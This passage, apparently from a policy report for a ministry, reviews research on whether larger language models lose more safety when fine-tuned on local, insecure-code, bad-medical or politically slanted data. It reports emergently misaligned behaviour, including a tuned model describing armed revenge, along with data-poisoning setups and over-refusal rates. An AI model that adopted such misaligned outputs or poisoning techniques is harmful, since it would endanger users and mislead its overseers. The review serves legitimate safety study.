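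The comparison may make the larger models look safer than they are, because the ranking came from the 8B model and other examples might be riskier for the 32B. However, the five sets span the whole ranking, so a cluster of examples that made the 32B model less safe should have shown up in one of them. The fixed LoRA rank is a stronger objection, because it meant training a smaller share of the larger models' parameters, so those models may have learned less from the data, both good and bad.

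Zhu and colleagues tuned an earlier generation, Qwen2.5, on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The harmful-answer rate on HEx-PHI doubled from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent at 3B and rose from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent at 7B. At 14B it fell from 7.0 per cent to 6.3 in one run and to 4.7 in another. The training settings differed by size, but gentler training probably doesn't explain the 14B result. One of the 14B runs used the same learning rate and number of examples as the 3B run, but it made five passes through the data instead of three and used smaller batches, so it updated the model far more often.

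Small models don't always lose safety either. After tuning on similar data, the rate for the 4B Gemma 3 fell from 12.7 to 5.0 per cent. The results for the two Qwen generations give some reason to expect a 14B or 32B model to retain its refusals better than a 7B or 8B model, but neither study included a model above 32B, and the ministry's 70B option remains untested.

### Dense models and mixtures

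*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four dense models of 1B to 7B parameters with four mixture-of-experts models from the same developers. After tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points in the dense models and 3.6 in the mixture-of-experts models.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. Three of the mixtures hardly changed, but the fourth, Mixtral 8x7B, rose by 14.2 points, more than the 11.3 of its dense counterpart, Mistral 7B. In the Qwen pair, the dense 4B rose by 8.7 points while the mixture, with 30B total and 3B active parameters, stayed level. When the researchers used longer solutions, edited to include careless reasoning, the mixtures did worse on average, rising 16.8 points against 12.9 for the dense models. Each mixture also stores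 more parameters than its dense partner, so the comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of size. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing a mixture for its safety.

The content of the data mattered. When Yan and colleagues replaced the solutions with answers copied from the question, the rate did not rise.

They also tested four untuned Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, the harmful-answer rate was 15.4 per cent at 4B, 9.8 at 8B and 7.6 at 32B. Reasoning raised these rates to 22.9, 15.7 and 23.1, so the 32B model no longer had the lowest rate of the three. A ministry should therefore test refusals in the mode the public will use.

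### Refusals in the local language

A proper test for the ministry's purpose would give the same harmful requests to several sizes of one model family, in English and in the local language, before and after tuning them all on the same local data. No published study appears to have done this. Guo and colleagues note that their results are mainly for English.

Existing results establish that tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. They don't show how much safety a model would lose in a particular language, such as Sinhala. The model may already refuse harmful requests less reliably in Sinhala if the developer wrote most of the safety examples in English, and tuning on Sinhala text might affect Sinhala refusals more than English ones. Tuning can affect languages unevenly, as it did with Perplexity's retuned DeepSeek model, which changed far more in English than in Chinese. Unless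 the ministry tested the model in both languages before tuning, it would not know which failures the tuning had caused.

The form of the local data probably matters too. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then tuned it on harmless tasks. Its average harmful-answer rate over three tests was 66 per cent after tuning on 5,000 mathematics problems, but 6 per cent after 5,000 film reviews that it only had to label as positive or negative. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B's harmful-answer rate was also low, at 1.8 per cent, after tuning on the set with the shortest answers (about three tokens each), though they found no consistent link between length and risk. Survey answers are just as short, so tuning on them may weaken refusals less than tuning on written advice would. But survey tuning usually has the model answer as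 a persona, and *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) lists role-play among three features of harmless data that affect safety.

### Mixing in safety examples

The obvious remedy is to add harmful requests with proper refusals to the tuning data, so that the loss does depend on them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse training that minimises

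task loss + λ × safety loss

where λ sets the weight on safety. A ministry rarely has the developer's own safety data, so it has to use a substitute. The theorem bounds the safety lost by a term proportional to 1/λ plus terms that grow with the mismatch between the substitute and the original. Raising λ therefore helps only up to a point if the substitute teaches a different kind of refusal.

For the task, the bound is

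task performance lost ≤ λ × Σ q(x) × D(x)

The sum is over requests x that occur in both data sets. q(x) is the share of the safety data that x makes up, and D(x) measures how much the answers to x differ between the two sets. If the sets share no requests, the bound is zero. The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to learn both sets perfectly, which is more plausible for a large model than for a small one, but parameter count doesn't appear in the theorem. Chen and colleagues tested only Llama 2 7B, used general instructions in place of safety data, and measured loss rather than harmful answers.

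In *SafeMERGE* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B tuned on mathematics data with 100 safety examples mixed in gave harmful answers to 15.7 per cent of HEx-PHI requests. The rate was 9.4 per cent with 500 safety examples and 7.2 per cent with 2,500. Mathematics scores did not fall. In *MoE-RBench* (2024), 500 safety examples reduced harmful answers more in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models.

Safety examples can also repair a model after it has been tuned on harmless data. Guo and colleagues needed only ten to bring the harmful-answer rate back to zero after tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after tuning on 5,000. Having people write 500 safety examples in the local language would cost about $830 at ten minutes per example and $10 an hour, whatever the size of the model.

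### Limiting how far the weights move

Chen and colleagues also analyse tuning that keeps the parameters within a distance ε of the original model. This needs no safety data. The guarantee is

safety gap after ≤ safety gap before + L × ε

where L is the steepest rate at which safety can worsen near the original parameters. Nobody has measured how L changes with model size. A limit chosen on a small model will not carry over in any case, because the distance adds up changes over all the parameters. With the same ε, a typical parameter in a 70B model can move only about a quarter as far as one in a 4B model.

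The matching bound for the task leaves out ε. That can't be right when the limit on parameter movement is very tight, since a model whose parameters hardly move learns very little. In the experiments, limiting movement protected the original behaviour, but the model learned the new task less well than it did with mixed-in data.

Zhu and colleagues tried a narrower limit, penalising only changes in the model's internal states along the line between refusing and complying. This restored safety in the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models and kept the gains in reasoning. They did not apply it to the 14B model, where tuning had not reduced safety.

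### Continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without erasing what it learned from the earlier ones. Alssum and colleagues treated safety as the earlier task and compared several of the field's methods on Llama 2 7B. Each cell in the table gives the harmful-answer rate after harmless tuning, followed by the score on the new task.

| | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
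|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |

Dark experience replay and A-GEM both store safety examples, here one for every 20 task examples. Replay trains the model to reproduce the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token. A-GEM checks each update against the stored examples and removes any part that would make their refusals less likely. Learning without forgetting needs no safety examples, because it keeps the model's internal states on the new data close to those of the safe model. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each parameter matters for safety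 and penalises changes to the important ones. It worked badly on mathematics and cut the score on code by more than half.

Replay can make a model too cautious. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the model tuned with replay refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0 per cent for learning without forgetting and 1.3 per cent for ordinary tuning.

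Alssum and colleagues tested no models larger than 7B, but the cost at larger sizes can be calculated using the earlier arithmetic. The table assumes that the ministry adds 7,500 safety examples of the usual length, and that replay and learning without forgetting both run the frozen original model alongside the tuned one.

| | 4B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA run | $0.91 | $16 |
| Added by mixing in safety examples | $0.05 | $0.80 |
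| Added by dark experience replay | $0.07 | $1.20 |
| Added by learning without forgetting | $0.46 | $8 |
| Extra memory to limit movement, full tuning | 8 GB | 140 GB |
| Extra memory for elastic weight consolidation, full tuning | 16 GB | 280 GB |

The extra memory holds a copy of the original parameters and, in elastic weight consolidation, an importance score for each. A 70B model would need at least two to four more H100s. The methods that rely on safety examples need few extra resources at any model size, so resource limits are no reason to leave them out.

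### Refusals the ministry means to change

Local tuning is sometimes meant to change what a model refuses. Suppose the country lets adults grow a few cannabis plants at home, and the ministry wants its assistant to explain how to do so within the law. In a test of 100 harmful requests, ten are about growing cannabis. The model refuses 95 requests before tuning, including those ten, and 85 afterwards. It may have learned to answer the cannabis questions and kept all its other refusals, or it may still refuse those questions and have started helping with ten requests about fraud or weapons. Safety retention is 89 per cent in both cases.

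A local rule can also require more refusals. If a country bans publishing opinion polls in the week before an election, the assistant must decline to say who is ahead that week, even though the original model would answer. A test of unnecessary refusals would count this as a fault. HEx-PHI has a similar weakness because national laws differ on some of its categories, including political campaigning, adult content and tailored financial advice.

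The remedies can hold back wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. If the ministry's safety examples include refusals about cannabis, replay will teach the model to keep refusing, and the two data sets will conflict in the way Chen and colleagues' bound describes. Learning without forgetting could hold back the local tuning more generally, because it acts on the local examples. The ministry should therefore remove the cannabis refusals from its safety data and add refusals about polls. It also needs separate scores for requests the model must still refuse, requests it should now answer and requests it should now decline. The ministry must also give the judge model the local rules, or the judge may mark lawful advice as harmful.

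## Safety after tuning on harmful or slanted data

Local data can contain material the ministry never meant to teach, such as a common prejudice against a minority, a dangerous folk remedy or one party's account of a disputed event. Among models from 2024, larger ones took up a political slant faster than smaller ones. Researchers disagree about whether larger models are also more prone to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model's behavior broadly harmful. A study from May 2026 found emergent misalignment consistently only in open models above 200B parameters, while one from November 2026 found no link with size among models from 4B to 70B.

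### How bad examples spread

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by tuning models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the tuned models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the training requests openly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, even though the answers were the same. A training example that reports a prejudice as something people believe may likewise do less harm than one that states it as fact, but this is an extrapolation from findings on code.

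Giordani argues that the harmful behaviour predates the tuning, which wears away the safety training that had covered it up. The evidence comes from three versions of a 32B Qwen model: the base model, the chat model and a chat model tuned on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code model gave similar probabilities to a violent answer, while the original chat model gave it a much lower probability. A second piece of evidence is weaker. Giordani reports that insecure-code examples and teaching examples push the model's parameters in opposing directions, but the calculation first subtracts an average, and subtracting the average of all the examples makes any two distinct groups look opposed.

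If tuning does wear away safety training, a model with more of it has more to lose, whatever its size.

### Insecure code from 4B to 671B

The widest comparison of model sizes comes from Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They tuned 12 open models from four families, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on insecure code. They also tuned a second copy of each model on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad content from the ordinary degradation that any tuning causes. They trained the open models for one pass through 5,400 examples, using LoRA at rank 32.

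Each tuned model then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, on subjects such as deception, power and violence. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The measure of misalignment is

misalignment = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After tuning on secure code, it continued with "end the friendship", but after tuning on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun.

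The researchers ran the whole comparison twice with different random seeds, which control the randomness in training. Bold figures mark a statistically significant rise in misalignment.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 37B | **3.06** | **4.42** |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 671B | 37B | 1.34 | **2.29** |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | **1.02** | **1.21** |
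| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 5.1B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 70B | 0.99 | **2.06** |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chat | 70B | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 30B | 3B | 0.34 | **1.00** |
| Qwen3-30B, chat | 30B | 3B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 3.6B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 8B | 0.07 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 8B | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 4B | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

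Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned in both runs, and three more models did in one run. GPT-4o also became misaligned, by 2.38 points. Across all 13 models, larger models tended to be more misaligned (r = 0.67, p = 0.012).

### What the correlation rests on

Only four of the 13 models have more than 120B parameters, and two of those are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Among the other nine, the averages of the two runs give a correlation of about 0.3, which could easily be chance. The size of GPT-4o is also uncertain because OpenAI has not published it, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200B.

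They counted total parameters for the mixture-of-experts models, and the correlation with size depends heavily on this choice. Over the 12 open models, the averages correlate with total parameters at about 0.8, but with active parameters at only about 0.4, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few models. Recalculating over all 13 models with total parameters also gives about 0.8 rather than the published 0.67, so the published figure may use slightly different inputs. By the geometric-mean rule described earlier, Qwen3-235B would behave like an ordinary model of about 72B, yet Llama 3.3 70B showed no misalignment.

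Models of equal size also differed widely. The finished DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 3.74 points and its base version 1.82. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 1.53 and Llama 3.3 70B about zero. Chance also had a large effect. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B doubled from one run to the next, and two runs are too few to measure that variation.

Models that were better aligned before tuning lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after the researchers controlled for size. But starting alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure and secure runs (r = −0.15), so the first correlation may not support Giordani's account. Well-aligned models may instead lose more from any tuning, while insecure code adds about the same harm regardless of starting alignment. Both losses would matter to the ministry, since its users would get the bad answers whatever caused them.

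### Reckless medical advice

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice in place of code. All 12 open models became misaligned, including the 4B, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. With this data, size affected only how badly a model behaved, not whether it became misaligned.

Part of the rise came directly from the training task. A model trained to give patients dangerous advice will do badly on questions about human safety and harm, which made up much of the test. The higher correlation may mean that larger models learned the bad advice more thoroughly, rather than that they applied it more widely.

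A test of truthfulness is less open to this objection, because its questions cover common misconceptions on many subjects. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful after the medical tuning, and the drop also tended to be greater in larger models (r = 0.72). Six models became less truthful after tuning on each kind of data, and four did not after either. This suggests that some models are more vulnerable than others whatever the data, though with 12 models the pattern was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

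### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping, which means saving copies of the model during training and releasing one from before the misalignment appears. They tested the copies and kept the last one that did not differ significantly from its secure-code twin. They then worked out how much of the task it had learned:

task learned = (security at start − security now) / (security at start − security at end)

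The security score measures how safe the model's code is, so it falls as the model learns to write insecure code. If the score starts at 90 and ends at 10, a copy that scores 18 has learned 90 per cent of the task.

In the code runs, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. The seven runs that ended in significant misalignment had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by their last safe copy. The medical runs were very different. The table lists the five models involved, with medical progress measured by the fall in training loss.

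| Model | Code: task learned at the last safe copy | Medical: progress at the last safe copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93% and 100% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 99% | no safe copy |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% and 75% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 100% | 4% |

The 11 models that had any safe medical copy had made 39 per cent of their progress on average by that point, and none had reached 90 per cent. The models became misaligned as they learned to give bad advice, so stopping early meant giving up most of the training. Loss of truthfulness was easier to avoid by stopping early, and four of the six models with a safe copy on the truthfulness test had made at least 90 per cent of their progress.

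Misalignment can also begin very early. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 code runs, the last safe copy was from step 8, after about 1,000 examples. The ministry plans to use 150,000 examples, so if its data were as bad throughout, training would pass that point in the first 1 per cent of the run.

Testing the copies is cheap. At 100 tokens per completion and the earlier rate for ordinary use, a 70B model could write the answers for eight copies for about 40 cents, though someone would also have to score them. Finding a suitable comparison is harder. Schreiber and Goldstein had a clean version of every data set, but a ministry that could produce one would train on it instead. A ministry can compare each copy with the untuned model, but then it can't separate the effect of bad examples from the ordinary degradation that tuning causes.

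A finding of "not significantly different" also doesn't establish that a model is safe. Under some instructions, the two largest models often gave misaligned answers even when their training had been stopped early. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 45 per cent of the time, much closer to the version trained on secure code (36 per cent) than to the fully trained version (74 per cent). With several hostile or code-related instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did so 43 to 48 per cent of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52 to 53 per cent. Qwen3-235B had apparently already become misaligned by then, though the ordinary test didn't detect it.

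OpenAI does not provide copies of its models saved partway through training, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default. Misalignment fell by about three-quarters, and the model still learned 98 per cent of the task. Developers can try a low learning rate on a model of any size at no extra expense.

### Evidence from smaller models

Two earlier studies point in opposite directions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) covered models from 1B to 32B and found the larger ones, if anything, less misaligned (r = −0.63, p = 0.07). Those two numbers imply about nine models, and Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that the comparison had only a 49 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. They see no conflict with their own results, because misalignment was rare throughout that range and may become common only above 200B.

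The other study does not fit that explanation well. *Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) reports that after tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B between 0 and 9 per cent. That is a large difference between two models in the same family, both well below 200B parameters. The 32B model showed no misalignment after tuning on insecure code, so any threshold must depend on the data.

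A larger test followed in November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tuned eight open models of 4B to 70B on 13 data sets, including insecure code, bad advice on health, law and careers, and misaligned political opinions. They measured eight kinds of behaviour with 3,202 test items and left out items on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

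shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that discriminates in 20 per cent of its answers before tuning and 60 per cent afterwards has a shift of 0.5, because its rate has moved halfway to the worst possible rate of 100 per cent.

The last column below shows how far models trained to make up facts learned to do so on subjects outside the training data.

| Model | Released | Average shift | Shift in discrimination | Making up facts after training to do so |
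|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | March 2025 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Ministral 3 14B | December 2025 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

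Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and safety, and the figures in their table have a correlation of almost exactly zero. Comparisons within model families are more useful. The two Gemma 3 models did equally well, and the 32B Qwen3 did slightly better than the 8B. Each model had only one run per data set, so the small Qwen3 difference may be due to chance.

The two newest models look the safest, but the tuning may not have changed them much, since they barely learned to make up facts when the researchers trained them to (last column). Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA had little effect on Qwen3.8 27B because the model's design puts most of its token-mixing layers out of LoRA's reach. If so, the same settings might not teach it local norms either. The last column is based on only 23 test questions, so it is a rough check.

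Some of the apparent misalignment behind Ministral's high score may be plain error, since tuning lowered its results on tests of general ability by nearly 7 points.

Most studies of emergent misalignment use eight open questions that Betley and colleagues chose. After tuning on insecure code, the models in this experiment had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but discrimination had shifted by 0.18. A ministry that relied on the eight questions could therefore miss what matters most to it, so a public assistant needs its own test of how it treats local minorities.

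### Repairing a misaligned model

Model size may affect how well later tuning repairs a model, as well as how much harmful tuning damages it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They asked each test question ten times and kept the most harmful answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness reached 0.80 for the full model, 0.60 for the mini version and 0.73 for nano, the smallest. After tuning on insecure code, mini was the most harmful at 0.56, so harmfulness did not rise steadily with size in either case.

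Vaugrante and colleagues then trained the trivia models on the correct answers to the same questions. Harmfulness fell to 0.18 for the full model but stayed at about 0.55 on average for the two smaller versions. This fits the idea, discussed under elasticity, that larger models change more readily in either direction. But they trained nano at a twentieth of the learning rate they used for the others, and OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes.

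The harmful answers were unrelated to trivia, so the ministry could not have found the cause by looking at them alone. It would have had to check the training data for plain factual mistakes.

### Political slant

Local data is more likely to come from a one-sided source than to contain insecure code. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of slanted data on 24 open models of 1.5B to 72B parameters from eight families, all now at least two years old. Their example was a company that wants a balanced assistant for news editing but has collected articles that lean one way. Each training set held 5,000 examples. Most were passages from books, and up to 2 per cent were hostile answers to questions about the American politician Joe Biden. In a separate experiment, the bad examples were helpful answers to harmful requests.

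They fitted a line to the results:

learned behaviour = a + b × log(parameters)

The constant a varied with the family and with the share of bad data, so the slope b reflects differences in size within families. After five passes, b was 0.063 for harmful behaviour (p = 0.001) and 0.040 for slant (p = 0.022). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on harmful behaviour and 0.09 higher on slant, on scales from 0 to 1. A third experiment, which taught models to write flawed code under certain conditions, also gave a positive slope, but it was not significant.

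The effect on slant was modest and became significant only from the fourth pass through the data. After one pass, which is all the ministry plans, b was 0.021 (p = 0.40).

In Gemma 2, by contrast, larger versions took up less slant and less harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues note that the 2B version was unusually vulnerable, and suggest that the cause may be distillation, the imitation of a stronger model, which Google used only for the 2B and 9B versions. When they excluded Gemma 2, the link between size and slant was significant after every pass, including the first.

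This study compares sizes within many more model families than Schreiber and Goldstein's does, so it is the better evidence for a general effect of size up to 72B. It uses the same learning rate and LoRA rank throughout, but a fixed rank is more likely to hinder learning in large models than to help it.

Larger models may learn more from each example, as Bowen and colleagues suggest. If so, a 70B model tuned by the ministry would need fewer examples to learn local customs, but also fewer to learn a mistake. In the harmless-data experiments in the previous section, however, larger Qwen3 models kept their refusals better. The two findings are compatible because those examples contained no harmful behaviour for a larger model to learn.

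### From one topic to others

Bowen and colleagues tested for slant by asking more questions about the same politician. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether a slant on one subject spreads to others. They tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of factually defensible answers. The answers in the economics and music sets did not mention parties or politicians.

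A language model then rated the tuned model's answers on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, using a left–right scale from 0 to 1. Tuning on 200 answers that favoured free markets moved the model's answers on other subjects 0.19 to the right, while tuning on 200 left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them 0.17 to the left. Tuning on fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant concerned with structural unfairness, moved them 0.15 to the left. Even a balanced economics set moved them slightly to the right.

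Sometimes the shift went much further. Tuning on 100 answers that preferred country music raised a model's score for extreme right-wing content from 0.09 to 0.65 on questions designed to draw it out. On an existing opinion survey that needs no model as judge, the economics models moved in the expected directions, but only by a few hundredths. The large effects seem to appear mainly when users raise provocative subjects, as users of a public website will.

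The same economics data had less effect on the 12B Gemma 3, which moved 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left. Model size could explain the difference, but GPT-4.1's size is not public and the two models went through different training procedures.

Tuning on slanted data can change a model's political answers without giving it a coherent ideology. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of the 32B Qwen2.5, one tuned to support sports teams from the American coasts and the other to support teams from the South. Their answers to nine political questions changed, and some became radical, but the coastal version did not become reliably liberal, nor the southern one reliably conservative. The ministry would therefore have trouble predicting the side effects of its tuning data by reading it.

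Mixing in general-purpose examples reduces the slant somewhat. When Graham and colleagues added as many ordinary assistant examples as economics ones, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift, and what remained was still significant on all ten political and cultural themes. The right-leaning model kept a significant shift on only two.

### How close the test data comes to local data

Insecure code and reckless medical advice are poor substitutes for local-norm data in one respect, because every example is bad. If 1 per cent of the ministry's examples were harmful, that would be 1,500 examples. This is more than DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on before it became misaligned, but they would be mixed with 99 times as many good ones. Bowen and colleagues' mixtures, with 0.5 to 2 per cent bad data, are more realistic.

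Medical advice is much closer in subject to local customs than code is. Local customs include beliefs about food, illness and childbirth, and a data set that records them faithfully will contain some that are dangerous. Graham and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about food safety and then tested whether it challenged users with dangerous delusions. Its score for doing so was 0.74 out of 1 before tuning and 0.10 after tuning on pseudoscientific answers. Tuning on accurate answers written in the tone of a wellness magazine also lowered the score, to 0.58. A ministry that checked only the facts in its examples would not have caught the problem with the accurate answers.

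The medical experiments also give a better idea of what early stopping could do for a ministry. Prejudice in data about family or religion is closely related to the behaviour the ministry wants to teach, much as bad medical advice was closely related to the test of misalignment. If training stopped before the model picked up the prejudice, the model might not have learned much about family or religion either.

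Tuning on survey answers may be less risky than tuning on advice, because survey answers attribute each view to a particular kind of person. Similarly, tuning on insecure code did not cause misalignment when the user in the training examples openly asked for it. Ziaei's survey-tuned 70B model, for instance, still rejected wife-beating when answering for each respondent, but the study did not test how the model behaved outside surveys.

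The data sets most like a ministry's are the one-sided answers about a politician, the workplace-policy and economics sets, and the political opinions that Domingues and colleagues included among their 13. Most come from American or general English-language debates. Only the answers about the politician have a separate published test of the effect of model size, so that test is the closest to direct evidence on slanted local data. None of these studies compares model sizes on prejudice between ethnic or religious groups outside the West, or on bad examples in a language such as Sinhala.

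The ministry can get a rough warning before it trains anything. Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the untuned model's prompt and asked it about unrelated subjects. When the examples changed its answers, tuning usually changed them further in the same direction. But tuning also changed answers on subjects where the prompt had no effect, and the most extreme answers appeared only after tuning.
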